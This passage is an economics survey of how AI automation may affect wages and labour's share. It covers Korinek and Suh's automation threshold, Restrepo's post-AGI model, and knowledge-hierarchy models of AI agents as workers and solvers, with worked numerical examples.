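As the threshold rises, firms spread machines over more tasks and workers crowd into fewer. Eventually a worker adds as much in an automated task as in any other. From then on, people also do some of the tasks that machines can do. Output becomes A(K + L), where A is overall productivity, and a worker and a machine each earn A because firms can replace one with the other. The threshold at which this happens depends only on the amounts of capital and labour, not on the elasticity of substitution.

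The elasticity does affect how wages get there. Suppose there is one unit of capital and one of labour, A is 1 and the elasticity is 0.5, so that tasks are poor replacements for each other. While labour is scarce, output and the wage are

Y = 1 / (Φ² + (1 − Φ)²)

w = (1 − Φ)² × Y²

| Share of tasks automated (Φ) | Output | Wage | Return on capital | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 100% |
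| 0.25 | 1.60 | 1.44 | 0.16 | 90% |
| 0.29 | 1.71 | 1.46 | 0.25 | 85% |
| 0.40 | 1.92 | 1.33 | 0.59 | 69% |
| 0.50 and above | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 50% |

The first machines help workers a great deal, because idle capital takes over tasks that had used scarce labour. The wage peaks when machines can do 29 per cent of tasks. As that share rises to 50 per cent, output grows by another 17 per cent but the wage falls by 31 per cent, back to its level before there were any machines.

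Korinek and Suh also give a case with ten times as much capital as labour and an elasticity of 0.2. Labour now stays scarce until machines can do ten elevenths of all tasks, and wages rise for much longer. Solving the model shows that wages peak at about 6.8 times their starting level, when Φ is a little over 0.8. The wage bill then drops by about 85 per cent before Φ reaches 0.91. The extra capital makes the eventual loss much larger because it first raised wages.

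Korinek explains this result historically in a lecture, *The Economics of Transformative AI*. Before the Industrial Revolution, land was the scarce factor and an additional worker produced barely enough to live on. Since then, machines have multiplied faster than people, which made labour scarce and raised living standards about twentyfold in the advanced economies. In his view, wages would lose the support of that scarcity if server farms and robots made labour as easy to reproduce as capital.

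No statistic measures Φ, so it is hard to say how close any real economy is to the peak. Korinek and Suh start their simulations at 0.608 because that value reproduces a labour share of 66 per cent. In his lecture, Korinek puts the purely cognitive part of the economy at 10 to 20 per cent, so AI without capable robots would leave a lot of work above the threshold.

### Does human work have a hardest task?

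Suppose first that complexity has no upper limit, as in the Pareto distribution that Korinek and Suh use. If computing power grows at a steady rate, machines take over a constant percentage of the remaining tasks each year, so people always have some left. If the distribution has a thick tail, meaning many very complex tasks, automation is slower and wages can rise forever. If the tail is too thin, automation outpaces the economy's ability to build machines for people to work alongside, and wages collapse even though people still have some tasks.

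In the bounded case, there is a most complex task that a human brain can do, and machines reach it in finite time. Machines can then replace every worker in every task, so the wage falls to A. The argument for a bound is that the brain is a physical system with finite computing capacity. The continual invention of new work for people, as in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, protects wages only if the new tasks lie above the threshold. Once machines can do everything a brain can do, they can also do any new task that a person could.

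### The race between automation and capital

Machines that can do a task in principle don't affect the wage much until firms have enough of them. Korinek and Suh therefore describe wages as the result of a race between automation and capital accumulation. In their simulations, households save part of their income to buy more machines, and once machines can do nearly everything, capital and output grow by 18 per cent a year. This figure is (0.5 − 0.1 − 0.04)/2, where 0.5 is the yearly output of a unit of capital, 0.1 is depreciation, 0.04 is the households' discount rate and 2 measures how much they dislike uneven consumption.

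With unbounded complexity, the long-run result depends on how that 18 per cent compares with the share of remaining tasks that machines take over each year. If the share is 9 per cent or less, capital keeps up and wages grow at twice the rate of automation, so a share of 1 per cent gives wage growth of 2 per cent a year. Between 9 and 18 per cent, capital is the constraint and faster automation slows wage growth, from 18 per cent a year at a share of 9 per cent to 12 per cent a year at a share of 12 per cent. Above 18 per cent, wages fall to A and stay there.

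In the middle range wages grow more slowly than output, so labour's share of income tends to zero while workers get steadily richer. (Korinek and Suh's proposition gives the limit as one, but their proof and the growth rates both imply zero.)

They also simulate four scenarios for the next few decades.

| Scenario | Automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of remaining tasks a year, without end | Grow roughly in line with output, at about 2% a year |
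| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Grow slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, followed by a long tail of hard ones | Collapse, then recover from around year 9 |

In both AGI scenarios, the wage falls 64 per cent, from 1.40 to 0.50, while output keeps growing by 18 per cent a year. The fourth scenario is the most hopeful for workers who live through a sudden wave of automation. Their wages collapse because the economy has too few machines for all the newly automated tasks, then recover once there are enough machines to make workers scarce again.

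The effect of the last few tasks on the wage is clearest if savers supply unlimited capital at the lowest return they accept, 14 per cent in these simulations. The wage would then be about 1.5 with 61 per cent of tasks automated, 13.7 with 90 per cent and more than 1,100 with 99 per cent, but it would drop to 0.5 when machines took over the final task. Reaching a wage of 13.7 would take about 19 times the original capital, and reaching one above 1,100 about 1,900 times, so machines may well take over the final task before the economy accumulates that much capital.

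Some capital is also useful for only one purpose. An office building can't run a language model, so when a batch of tasks suddenly becomes automatable, people keep doing them until firms have bought enough compute. Korinek and Suh show that wages fall during this build-up and start to rise again once firms have enough compute to do all of these tasks without people.

A fixed factor such as land or minerals makes it harder for labour to stay scarce. When Korinek and Suh give it a 10 per cent share of income in the business-as-usual scenario, wages peak after about ten years. After 25 years labour is no longer scarce, even though there is still an infinite tail of tasks that only people can do. Automating research works in the opposite direction, because it raises A and therefore the wage that workers fall back on. In this version, if machines do enough of both research and production, output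 and wages grow without limit in finite time. Korinek and Suh expect that fixed factors would eventually stop this, but they don't combine the two extensions in one model.

In these simulations a single representative household earns all the wages, owns all the machines and does all the saving. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) separates the savings of workers from those of the owners of capital and of "artificial labour", its term for machines that do human work and that investors can own and multiply. Automation reduces the wages out of which workers save, so it can reduce its own funding. Edhan and Hellman call the point at which machine income alone can pay for further automation "breakaway". Past that point, a collapse in wages no longer slows automation. An advance in automation can bring breakaway closer even if it lowers total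 output, because it moves income towards the people whose saving finances the next advance.

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) have since modelled the near term with more detail about the labour market. Their working paper from the Anthropic Institute, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, ranks pieces of work by the productivity of capital relative to labour. Capital does a piece of work if this ratio exceeds the ratio of the cost of capital to the wage. The ranking therefore depends on how productive people are as well as machines, and the threshold moves with prices. In the model, only cognitive occupations, such as management, sales and office work, are exposed to AI, and displaced workers have to search for other jobs.

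In their extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, GDP is 32 per cent higher than it would be without AI, and labour's share falls from 60 to 45 per cent. Cognitive wages are 11.5 per cent lower than they would be without AI, other wages are 34 per cent higher, and nearly one cognitive worker in five is unemployed. Labour is still scarce, so people in the unexposed occupations gain, as all workers do on the rising part of the earlier wage path. In the modest scenario, GDP is only 1.6 per cent higher. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios, which stop at 2030 largely because the model leaves out advances in robotics. The model therefore can't be used to study what happens when the threshold reaches physical work.

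### Superstar workers and reserved jobs

So far, all workers have lost their scarcity at the same time. Korinek and Suh also consider workers who differ in the most complex task they can do. This is Autor and Thompson's hierarchical expertise, with tasks ranked by how difficult they are for machines. Once the threshold passes the most complex task a worker can do, she competes with machines in all her tasks and earns the same return as they do. Workers who can do tasks above the threshold share those tasks, and their group shrinks as the threshold rises. If task complexity has no limit, the few superstars left may see their pay rise without bound while almost everyone else earns the same return as machines.

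In an economy with one unit each of capital and labour, half of the tasks automated and an elasticity of 0.5, everyone earns 1 if everyone can do every task. If the threshold has overtaken a fifth of workers, so that they can do only automated tasks, they earn 0.64 and the others earn 1.44. If the capital stock then rises to 10, the automated share of tasks to 80 per cent and the overtaken share of workers to 60 per cent, the overtaken workers earn 0.22 and the others earn 9.7. Overtaken workers do worse here than in Autor and Thompson's model, where they could still move into generic work that machines never become able to do. Capital accumulation protects workers as long as they are scarce, but it lowers the pay of overtaken workers by making the machines they compete with cheaper.

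This extension assumes that the same tasks are difficult for people and machines. If they aren't, the threshold may pass the hardest task a surgeon can do before it reaches any task a cleaner does, and the superstars would be whichever workers happened to do the tasks hardest to automate.

A society could also keep some jobs for people by choice. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and mention priests, judges and lawmakers. In the model, a second distribution describes which tasks society allows machines to do, separate from the tasks they can do. A government that wanted wages to grow as fast as possible would slow automation to the rate at which capital just keeps up, 9 per cent of remaining tasks a year with the values above. In the 20-year AGI scenario it would not need to intervene until year 14. Wages would then grow exponentially instead of collapsing, but the economy would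 eventually give up almost all the output it could have produced.

That cost makes the policy hard to sustain. Korinek and Suh repeat an earlier argument by Korinek and Juelfs that people may stop insisting on human judges once AI judges are demonstrably fairer, and may not be able to tell a robot priest from a human one. Keeping such jobs for humans could then delay automation without stopping it. The government in this exercise also cares only about wages, but people who owned enough of the machines might prefer the extra output.

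### Work after AGI

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that the threshold reaches the hardest task and asks what people do afterwards. In his model, AI can do every kind of work, including physical and social work, with some finite amount of compute, and the economy's stock of compute grows without limit. The compute required varies by kind of work and may be large enough that using people is the better choice.

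Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy or maintaining infrastructure, must expand for the economy to keep growing, and its price rises without limit if it doesn't. Supplementary work, which he suggests may include hospitality, the arts, design and judicial work, can stay at a fixed quantity without limiting growth. He shows that compute eventually does at least part of every kind of bottleneck work, while some supplementary work may still be done only by people.

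Comparative advantage does not keep compute out of essential work, even where people are relatively best at it. Suppose only people produced the economy's energy. As compute expanded everything else, the number of workers would still limit the energy supply, and the price of energy would rise until it was worth using compute to produce it. People could still work in the sector, but they would no longer limit its output. In supplementary work no such shortage develops, so firms may never find it worthwhile to use compute there.

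A worker's pay then depends on how much compute she saves. Suppose a unit of compute adds $2 to output, an hour of bookkeeping takes one unit to replicate and an hour of client advice takes ten. An accountant who can do both earns the most by giving advice, which frees ten units of compute and pays her $20 an hour. Doubling the stock of compute roughly doubles output but leaves her wage at $20. Her wage also stays the same if better algorithms halve the compute needed for every kind of work, because each unit of compute then produces twice as much. Her wage falls only if the compute needed to replicate her own work falls relative to that needed for other work.

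In Restrepo's account, workers in supplementary jobs that AI leaves alone earn less than it would cost to do their work with compute, because firms would automate the work if wages were higher. Doing a task that no machine does therefore doesn't guarantee good pay. In the unbounded case of Korinek and Suh's model, by contrast, the tasks that only people can do hold back the whole economy, so wages for those tasks can keep rising.

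Since wages stop growing and compute doesn't, labour's share of income goes to zero. Restrepo gives rough magnitudes in flops, or arithmetic operations per second. Estimates for the human brain range from 10^16 to 10^18 flops, and he puts the world's present computing capacity at about 10^21, the equivalent of 1,000 to 100,000 brains. On this measure, human brains together still have far more capacity than machines. But he cites an estimate that computing capacity could eventually reach 10^54 flops, and the capacity of ten billion brains would be negligible by comparison.

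Restrepo nevertheless finds that workers as a group earn more after AGI than before it. If a small, representative group of workers moved to a zone without AI and produced as people did before, they would produce output worth their old wages, and the rest of the economy would lose output worth their new wages. Production in competitive markets is already efficient, so the move can't raise total output, and the new wages must be at least as high as the old ones.

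This is compatible with the collapse in Korinek and Suh's simulations because the two results use different starting points. Restrepo compares AGI with an economy that has no compute at all. In the worked example with equal capital and labour, the wage is also 1 both without machines and after complete automation, so workers lose only relative to the 1.44 or so they earned in between. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) object to Restrepo's starting point in *Discussion*, their published comment on his chapter. They consider the gains to workers "much less assured" for an economy that starts, as today's does, from partial automation.

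Restrepo's account of the transition allows for such losses. If compute is scarce, firms automate a kind of work only when they have enough compute to make it worthwhile, and total wages rise smoothly. If compute is plentiful and algorithms are the constraint, firms automate each kind of work as soon as AI can do it, and a worker loses her scarcity premium at once when her last task is automated. Korinek and Suh's collapse follows this second path, since their workers earn a premium only while the threshold limits what machines can do. Thompson and colleagues expect compute to limit the automation of some tasks and algorithms to limit that of others.

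The argument about the AI-free zone also fails if the people in it need land or minerals that the AI economy also uses. In Korinek and Suh's version with a fixed factor, with one unit of the factor per worker, the wage is 0.45 without any machines and ends at 0.14. Restrepo replies that income from labour and land together would still rise, and that people own the land as well. But this helps only those who own land, and landownership is far more concentrated than the ability to work.

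Restrepo's premise of unlimited compute is also open to question. Thompson and colleagues report that annual gains in microprocessor performance fell from 52 per cent in 1994–2003 to 4 per cent in 2015–2018. Better algorithms have more than made up for this so far. Between 2014 and 2023, they improved the training of language models by as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have, but they too have theoretical limits. Thompson and colleagues also cite an estimate that, for computer vision tasks AI can already do, people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year.

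If compute levels off, people can keep even bottleneck work. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds a ceiling on compute to Restrepo's framework and considers an essential physical task. If replacing everyone who does that task would take more compute than the ceiling allows, some people keep doing it permanently. The effect is similar to that of an unbounded ladder, because machines never take over all the work.

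*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives a different reason why people might be missed. Compute makes tasks ever cheaper to carry out, but someone still has to verify the results, which takes scarce human time and long experience. On this view, a highly capable AI system could draft a corporate strategy for almost nothing, yet the firm would still need a person able to judge it. In Restrepo's model, compute can also do the checking, so the two accounts differ on whether AI can be trusted to check AI.

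Thompson and colleagues add that people watch sport for the human struggle, which no amount of compute can replace. Restrepo responds to the same point about therapists that enough compute can make up for the missing human touch, by providing an AI therapist that is always available and never tired. His argument is more convincing for therapy, where patients want to get better, than for sport.

In Restrepo's model, most income goes to the owners of compute. He suggests taxing compute to fund a universal income, or treating it as a public resource and sharing the returns. Thompson and colleagues worry that such unequal wealth could give the shareholders of AI firms overwhelming political power. Restrepo assumes that pay matches what workers add to output, but this might no longer hold if that happened, and people might need redistributive transfers to maintain their welfare.

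## Hard problems passed up to experts

In the models so far, a firm knows how hard each task is before it decides who or what should do it. In practice, often nobody knows until someone tries. A client's question about a tax form may take a minute to answer or turn into a dispute with the tax office. Knowledge-hierarchy models describe how firms cope with this uncertainty. They share Autor and Thompson's rule that a person can solve a problem only if her knowledge reaches its difficulty. But a worker who gets stuck can pass the problem up to someone who knows more, whereas under task bundling she would produce nothing.

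Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*, showed that a hierarchy is a natural arrangement when it is hard to match problems with the people who can solve them. Production workers learn to handle the common or easy problems, and specialists deal with the exceptions. If a firm could easily sort its problems in advance, it would send each one straight to the right person, and the earlier task models would describe the firm better.

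### How many workers one expert can help

Suppose that the difficulty of problems varies evenly from 0 to 1, so that a worker with knowledge z solves a share z of them and gets stuck on the remaining 1 − z. She tackles one problem in each period. When she gets stuck she asks a solver, who spends a fraction h of a period on the question whether or not he knows the answer. A team of n workers therefore takes up n × h × (1 − z) of the solver's time. He has one period to give, so he can serve

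n(z) = 1 / (h(1 − z))

workers. Economists call this number his span of control. With h = 0.5, a solver can serve five workers if their knowledge is 0.6 and ten if it is 0.8. He answers two questions per period in both cases, but better workers ask less often.

The team solves every problem up to the solver's level. Five workers at level 0.6 and a solver at level 0.9 solve 4.5 problems per period, while the same six people working separately would solve 3.9. The solver's time produces more in the team because he spends it only on problems the workers could not solve.

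Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2006), in *Organization and inequality in a knowledge economy*, turned this into a theory of the whole labour market, in which people of different skill compete for places in hierarchies. In their model, hierarchies make differences in knowledge and pay wider than they would be if everyone worked alone. Low-skilled workers learn less and earn relatively less.

In a simple version of the model, each person's knowledge is fixed, people are spread evenly over knowledge levels from 0 to 1, h is 0.5, and a solved problem is worth 1. In equilibrium, people with knowledge below 0.76 are workers and those above it are solvers. The best workers team up with the best solvers, because a solver can support a larger team of good workers, and a larger team makes the solver's knowledge more valuable. Pay runs from 0.36 at the bottom to 1.58 at the top, compared with 0 and 1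 if everyone worked alone. Average output is 0.69 instead of 0.50, a gain of 38 per cent.

Garicano and Hubbard, in *The Return to Knowledge Hierarchies*, estimate that hierarchies raise the output of American lawyers by at least 30 per cent. They obtained this figure by fitting Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg's model to data on lawyers' earnings and organisation, so it depends on the model being roughly right. The data were generally consistent with the model's main predictions.

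### AI agents as workers and solvers

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) adds AI to this labour market. Each unit of compute runs one AI agent, and all agents have the same knowledge, z_AI. An agent can do whatever a person with that knowledge can do: work on problems and pass the ones it can't solve to a person, answer human workers' questions, or work independently and abandon the problems it can't solve. No firm uses AI for both workers and solvers, because an AI solver has no knowledge that an AI worker lacks.

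Ide and Talamàs assume there is more compute than people can work with, so some agents always work independently. They also assume there are more problems worth pursuing than people and agents together have time for, so nobody is unemployed.

An agent that works independently solves z_AI problems per period, and competition makes this the rent for every agent. The rent then fixes the pay of everyone who works with AI. A worker with an AI solver produces z_AI and uses h(1 − z) of the solver's time, so she earns

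w(z) = z_AI × (1 − h(1 − z))

A person with knowledge s who oversees AI agents has time for 1/h questions per period. She can answer a share (s − z_AI)/(1 − z_AI) of them, since the agents have already dealt with everything below z_AI, so she earns

w(s) = (s − z_AI) / (h(1 − z_AI))

The AI knows at least as much as any human worker and no more than any human solver. The most knowledgeable solvers therefore oversee AI agents, which are the best workers available. Where firms also use AI as a solver, it helps the least knowledgeable workers. The remaining human workers and solvers work with each other.

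### Basic and advanced AI

Whether AI moves people towards harder or easier work depends on which job a person with the AI's knowledge would have held before AI. Ide and Talamàs call AI basic if that person would have been a worker and advanced if she would have been a solver. In the example, the dividing line is a knowledge level of 0.76.

Basic AI provides cheap labour for routine work. Firms want more solvers to oversee it, so the most knowledgeable workers become solvers. When the AI's knowledge, z_AI, is 0.25, a value that Ide and Talamàs use in a 2024 draft of *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, the least knowledgeable human solver has knowledge of 0.375, down from 0.76. In a population of 100 million, the number of firms with a solver and workers rises from 23.6 million to 62.5 million, most of them small.

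The least knowledgeable workers used to take their questions to a solver with knowledge of 0.76. They now take them to one at 0.375, and their pay falls by almost half. According to IESE Business School, where Ide and Talamàs work, these workers are left with the least successful managers because the best ones are using AI agents. Everyone with knowledge above 0.48 gains, and everyone below that level loses.

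Advanced AI instead moves people from solving problems into routine work. With z_AI at 0.85, AI is a cheap source of answers, so firms want more workers to ask the questions, and people with knowledge between 0.76 and 0.85 switch from solving to routine work. The least knowledgeable gain because AI gives them better answers than their old solvers did, and the most knowledgeable gain because they can oversee more capable agents. People between about 0.63 and 0.95 lose, including some who were well-paid specialists.

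The table gives results for five people whose knowledge is evenly distributed, with h = 0.5. The last column is for AI that can only give advice.

| Knowledge | Before AI | Basic AI (0.25) that acts alone | Advanced AI (0.85) that acts alone | Advanced AI (0.85) that only assists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Worker, 0.36 | Worker, 0.19 | Worker with AI solver, 0.43 | Worker with AI solver, 0.85 |
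| 0.3 | Worker, 0.50 | Independent, 0.30 | Worker with AI solver, 0.55 | Worker with AI solver, 0.85 |
| 0.5 | Worker, 0.62 | Oversees AI, 0.67 | Worker with human solver, 0.64 | Worker with AI solver, 0.85 |
| 0.8 | Solver, 0.89 | Oversees AI, 1.47 | Worker with human solver, 0.82 | Worker with human solver, 0.88 |
| 1 | Solver, 1.58 | Oversees AI, 2.00 | Oversees AI, 2.00 | Solver for people, 1.24 |
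| Average pay | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.87 |

Average pay rises more with the basic AI than with the advanced one. A basic agent rents for 0.25 and an advanced one for 0.85, so the owners of compute collect most of what the advanced AI adds.

Ide and Talamàs prove that only people at the extremes of the knowledge distribution gain from AI that acts alone. Some people at the top always gain, but some at the bottom gain only if the AI is good enough. In the example, the least knowledgeable person gains once z_AI passes 0.71. Someone whose knowledge exactly matches the AI's always loses, because agents that can do the same work have become plentiful.

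The line between basic and advanced AI is also higher in countries where communication takes less time or people know more, since each solver can help a larger team and fewer people need to be solvers. If h were 0.25 instead of 0.5, the line in the example would be at 0.88. An AI with knowledge of 0.82 would move people towards harder problems in the economy where h is 0.25 and towards routine work in the one where h is 0.5. Ide and Talamàs conclude that the same system could move people in rich countries towards harder problems and people in developing countries towards routine work, and that the reverse can't happen.

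Ide and Talamàs cite some anecdotal evidence for the effects of basic AI. In a 2022 survey of lawyers who handle mergers, automated document review let junior lawyers spend more time on clients and legal analysis. In a study of investment banks by Beane and Anthony, junior analysts lost contact with senior partners as AI took over the work they used to do together. Both findings fit the model, although the second also concerns how beginners learn, which the model leaves out because it holds knowledge fixed.

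### AI that only assists

Many AI tools give advice and leave the work to a person. Ide and Talamàs call such AI non-autonomous. In their model, it can act as a solver but not as a worker, so some compute stays idle and the rent on compute falls to zero. A worker who asks it for help keeps everything she produces and earns z_AI, no matter how little she knows.

With z_AI at 0.85, everyone below about 0.73 therefore earns 0.85. For the least knowledgeable, this is more than twice their old pay and twice what they would earn if the same AI could also act alone. The AI no longer competes with them for routine work, and its advice is free. People slightly above 0.73 still prefer to ask another person, because the AI could rarely solve a problem they can't. In this version of the model, a question can be passed up only once, so a worker who asks the AI can't then ask a human expert.

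In the example, an AI assistant lowers the pay of the most knowledgeable people from 1.58 to 1.24, because most of the workers who used to need them now ask the AI. They would earn 2.00 if the AI could act alone. Ide and Talamàs find that, in general, top experts may gain or lose from an assistant compared with having no AI, but they always earn less than they would with an equally knowledgeable AI that could do the work itself.

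Nobody uses an AI assistant whose z_AI is below 0.36, because the least knowledgeable person already earns that much with human help. The basic AI in the table would therefore leave everyone's pay unchanged if it could only advise, but would halve the pay of the least knowledgeable if it could act alone.

These results change how to interpret the experiments in which AI helped the least skilled workers most. Ide and Talamàs point out that those experiments tested assistants, such as software that suggests replies to customer-support staff. The experiments' findings may not extend to agents that research, draft and analyse by themselves. The same AI system can harm novices if it works autonomously, even if it helps them as an assistant.

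A government could respond by restricting AI to an advisory role. This would lower total output, since compute that could have done useful work would stay idle. In the example, labour income would rise from 0.71 to 0.87 per person, but the owners of compute would lose all their income from it. A restriction in one region may also achieve little. In *The Impact of AI on Global Knowledge Work*, Ide and Talamàs (2025) model an advanced economy that specialises in solving problems and an emerging economy that specialises in routine knowledge work. They find that banning autonomous AI in the emerging economy does little for its lower-skilled workers and harms its most knowledgeable people.

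### What sets the outcome in each model

In both the expertise model and the knowledge hierarchy, if machines can do only the easier work, people with more knowledge move to harder problems and the most expert gain. But in the expertise model, a worker just above the threshold is in a good position until the threshold reaches her, because people with less expertise still can't do her job. In the hierarchy, she is among the biggest losers, because a firm gets nearly the same output from an AI agent. The person at 0.3 can solve some problems that a basic AI at 0.25 can't, yet her pay falls by 40 per cent.

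The models also differ on people whom AI has overtaken. In Autor and Thompson's model, a worker loses her premium as soon as machines can do her hardest task. In the hierarchy, the person at 0.3 gains 10 per cent from an AI that knows far more than she does. She now does the work, and the AI answers her questions. This is possible because pursuing a problem takes time as well as knowledge, and compute is too scarce to pursue every problem. Her pay therefore depends on how far the AI is above or below her, and she may be better off if it is far ahead of her than if it has just caught up.

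With basic AI, people keep the hard problems and hand over the routine ones. With advanced AI, a person with knowledge of 0.8 gives up her role as an expert and returns to routine work, although the AI could also have done that work. Only people who know more than the AI remain solvers. In the example, they make up 15 per cent of the population when z_AI is 0.85 and 1 per cent when it is 0.99. At 0.99, the most knowledgeable person would oversee 200 AI agents, answer two questions per period and still earn 2.00. If the AI could solve everything, she would earn 1.00, because any agent could replace her. Ide and Talamàs confirm that the most knowledgeable people necessarily lose at that point. The loss comes with the last step of progress, as in Korinek and Suh's bounded case.

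### If compute outgrows the work

People who know less than an advanced AI keep their jobs only because there are more problems than anyone has time to pursue. In their 2024 draft, Ide and Talamàs also consider the case where compute exceeds the number of production opportunities. Firms then use AI for the first attempt at every problem, the rent on compute falls to zero, and everyone who knows less than the AI is unemployed. Everyone who knows more becomes a solver for AI agents, and their pay all follows the earlier formula for people who oversee agents. Those who would also oversee agents if compute were scarce earn the same in both cases. Those just above the AI's level, who would work alone or with other people if compute were scarce, earn less. For example, with a basic AI at knowledge level 0.25, a person at 0.3 earns 0.13 instead of 0.30.

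With z_AI at 0.25, a quarter of people would lose their jobs, but average pay across the whole population would rise from 0.69 before AI to 0.75. With z_AI at 0.85, 85 per cent would be out of work and average pay would fall to 0.15. The income would go to the owners of the opportunities, such as firms with customers or land, who would earn z_AI per opportunity.

Ide and Talamàs respond that abundant compute would create an incentive to move people and machines from pursuing opportunities to generating them. This is plausible, but their model fixes the number of opportunities and rules out AI that creates new ones, so it can't show whether the supply of opportunities would keep up with compute. The gains from advanced AI for workers at the bottom therefore depend on demand for knowledge work growing at least as fast as compute.

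### The cost of asking

The results for experts depend on h, the time it takes to help someone. The top solver's pay after AI is 1/h, so halving h doubles it. If h is above 0.75 in the example, helping takes so long that some people work alone even before AI arrives. Ide and Talamàs found that in this case everyone between the AI's level and the top can lose if the AI knows enough, while the most knowledgeable person's pay doesn't change. So AI that acts alone always benefits top experts only where helping takes little time.

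AI might itself change this cost, for example by summarising a problem before it reaches the expert. Ide and Talamàs keep h fixed and regard lower communication costs as a separate technology with different effects. Lower communication costs always move people out of solving and into routine work, because the best solvers can handle larger teams. In the example without AI, halving h reduces the share of solvers from 24 to 12 per cent. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg found that lower communication costs and lower learning costs have opposite effects on wage inequality, so a tool that reduces both could raise or lower inequality. *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (2026) examines how the effect of lower communication costs changes if coordination costs cannot fall below a positive minimum. By the formula for top pay, a minimum of 0.1 would limit the best solver's pay to 10 times the value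 of a solved problem.

In *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025), workers use AI that sometimes hallucinates, so they have to check its answers and correct its mistakes. As the AI becomes able to handle more of their problems, the best span of control first shrinks, because workers get through more problems and send more hard ones up to their manager. It later grows, because the AI and better-trained workers leave few questions for the manager. Firms also want their workers to know at least as much as before, and often more. If hallucinations are rare and the AI is capable enough, the hierarchy collapses into a single layer of workers with complete knowledge. In Ide and Talamàs's model, workers could know nothing and rely on a capable AI, because its answers never need checking.

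### More than one kind of knowledge

The easiest assumption to doubt is that a single number ranks everyone, AI included, since an AI system may know more law than any lawyer and still misread a client. Ide and Talamàs tested this assumption in their 2024 draft by adding a second dimension to every problem, in which people know everything and AI knows nothing. AI can then do much of the work but can't finish any of it without a person.

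The rent on compute falls to zero, everyone oversees AI agents, and a person earns 2 × max(z, z_AI) when h is 0.5. With z_AI at 0.85, even the least knowledgeable person earns 1.70, four times what she would earn with an AI that could act alone. All the gains go to labour and nobody is unemployed. Some people can still earn less if the AI has very little knowledge. With z_AI at 0.1, the least knowledgeable person earns 0.20 instead of 0.36, because the experts who used to help her now work with AI.

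In this version, one gap in the AI's knowledge protects everyone. *The Turing Valley* (Ide and Talamàs, 2024) studies what happens as such a gap closes, using a model with two kinds of knowledge, where AI is ahead of people in one and behind in the other. It also drops the assumption that helping takes less time than working on a new problem. With only one kind of knowledge, hierarchies would then be pointless, because the problems that reach the expert are harder than average and take her as long as new ones.

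An AI can solve 40 of 100 problems. Working alone, a person could solve 45, including 15 of the AI's 40. If the AI goes first, it passes her the other 60 and she solves 30 of them. Her success rate rises from 45 to 50 per cent, and her pay rises with it, because the AI's owners receive only what it would have earned alone. If the AI then improves and solves another 25 problems, five that she could have solved and 20 that neither could solve before, it passes her only 35, of which she solves 25. She receives fewer problems, but her success rate rises to 71 per cent, and her pay rises with it, because she spends less time on problems she cannot solve.

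The gain disappears if the person can build on the AI's partial work. If they could already solve those 20 problems by combining their knowledge, she would succeed on 50 of the 60 problems that reached her (83 per cent) before the improvement and on 25 of 35 (71 per cent) after it, so her pay would fall. Ide and Talamàs conclude that better AI can raise pay in this way only if people and AI can't fully combine what they know.

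The example also works only if the person and the AI are good at different problems. If the two kinds of difficulty were independent and evenly spread, she would always solve a smaller share of the AI's leftovers than of fresh problems, and she would do better working alone. Because everyone in this model has the same knowledge, it can't show who gains, the main question in the one-dimensional version.

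This casts doubt on the common practice of measuring what people add by comparing the results of people working with AI to those of AI alone on the same problems. In the example, AI alone goes from 40 solved problems to 65, and AI with a person goes from 70 to 90. The gap narrows from 30 to 25, yet the person's pay rises by over 40 per cent. Ide and Talamàs apply this to a 2025 experiment by Merali, in which more than 500 professionals did consulting, management and data-analysis tasks with one of 13 AI models. Larger models did much better alone but only slightly better with a person, so the gap shrank. That would be bad for the professionals if they and the AI worked on each problem together from the start, but not necessarily if they saw only the problems the AI had failed to solve.

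## What is hard for people may be easy for machines

Several economists have concluded that tasks are not automated in order from the least human expertise required to the most. They explain the order of automation by whether anyone can write down the rules of a task, how hard the machine is to build, what the human labour costs, or how easily a person can check the result.

Four tasks show where these accounts differ. A clerk enters invoices in a ledger, a cleaner disinfects a hospital ward, a lawyer reviews a contract for risky clauses, and a specialist diagnoses a rare disease. In Autor and Thompson's hierarchy, cleaning is generic work that machines never do. Machines take over the clerk's task first, then the lawyer's, then the specialist's.

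### Rules instead of rungs

The oldest rival account is the routine-task hypothesis. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, call a task routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules. They trace the idea to the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove patterns from instructions punched on cards. One surviving program uses more than 10,000 cards to weave a portrait of Jacquard. Computers later applied the same method to processing information.

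A routine task can be harder for people than a nonroutine one. Keeping accounts takes schooling, while most adults can drive through city traffic or read a scrawled cheque. In 2003 computers kept accounts but did not drive or read scrawled cheques, because nobody could state the rules for seeing and steering. Autor and colleagues take this explanation from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in 1966 that people know more than they can tell.

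Their examples include close matches to all four tasks. They expected computers to replace many people in record-keeping, but neither to replace janitors nor to help them much. In legal writing and medical diagnosis, they expected computers to make people more productive, for instance by giving lawyers fuller searches of past cases. So software makes the ledger entries, while the cleaner, the lawyer and the specialist keep their work.

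Their model needs no ladder to produce this. Output is

Q = (L_R + C)^(1 − β) × L_N^β

where L_R and L_N are the routine and nonroutine work that people do, C is computer capital, and β is the weight of nonroutine work. Computers replace routine labour one for one, so routine work can't pay more than a computer costs for the same output. If β is 0.5, halving the price of computing halves the pay for routine work and doubles the pay for nonroutine work. Each worker can do both kinds, though not equally well, and chooses whichever pays her more. A clerk who used to earn three times as much from routine work as she could from nonroutine work would now switch. Cleaning lies outside the model, because computers neither replaced cleaners nor helped them much.

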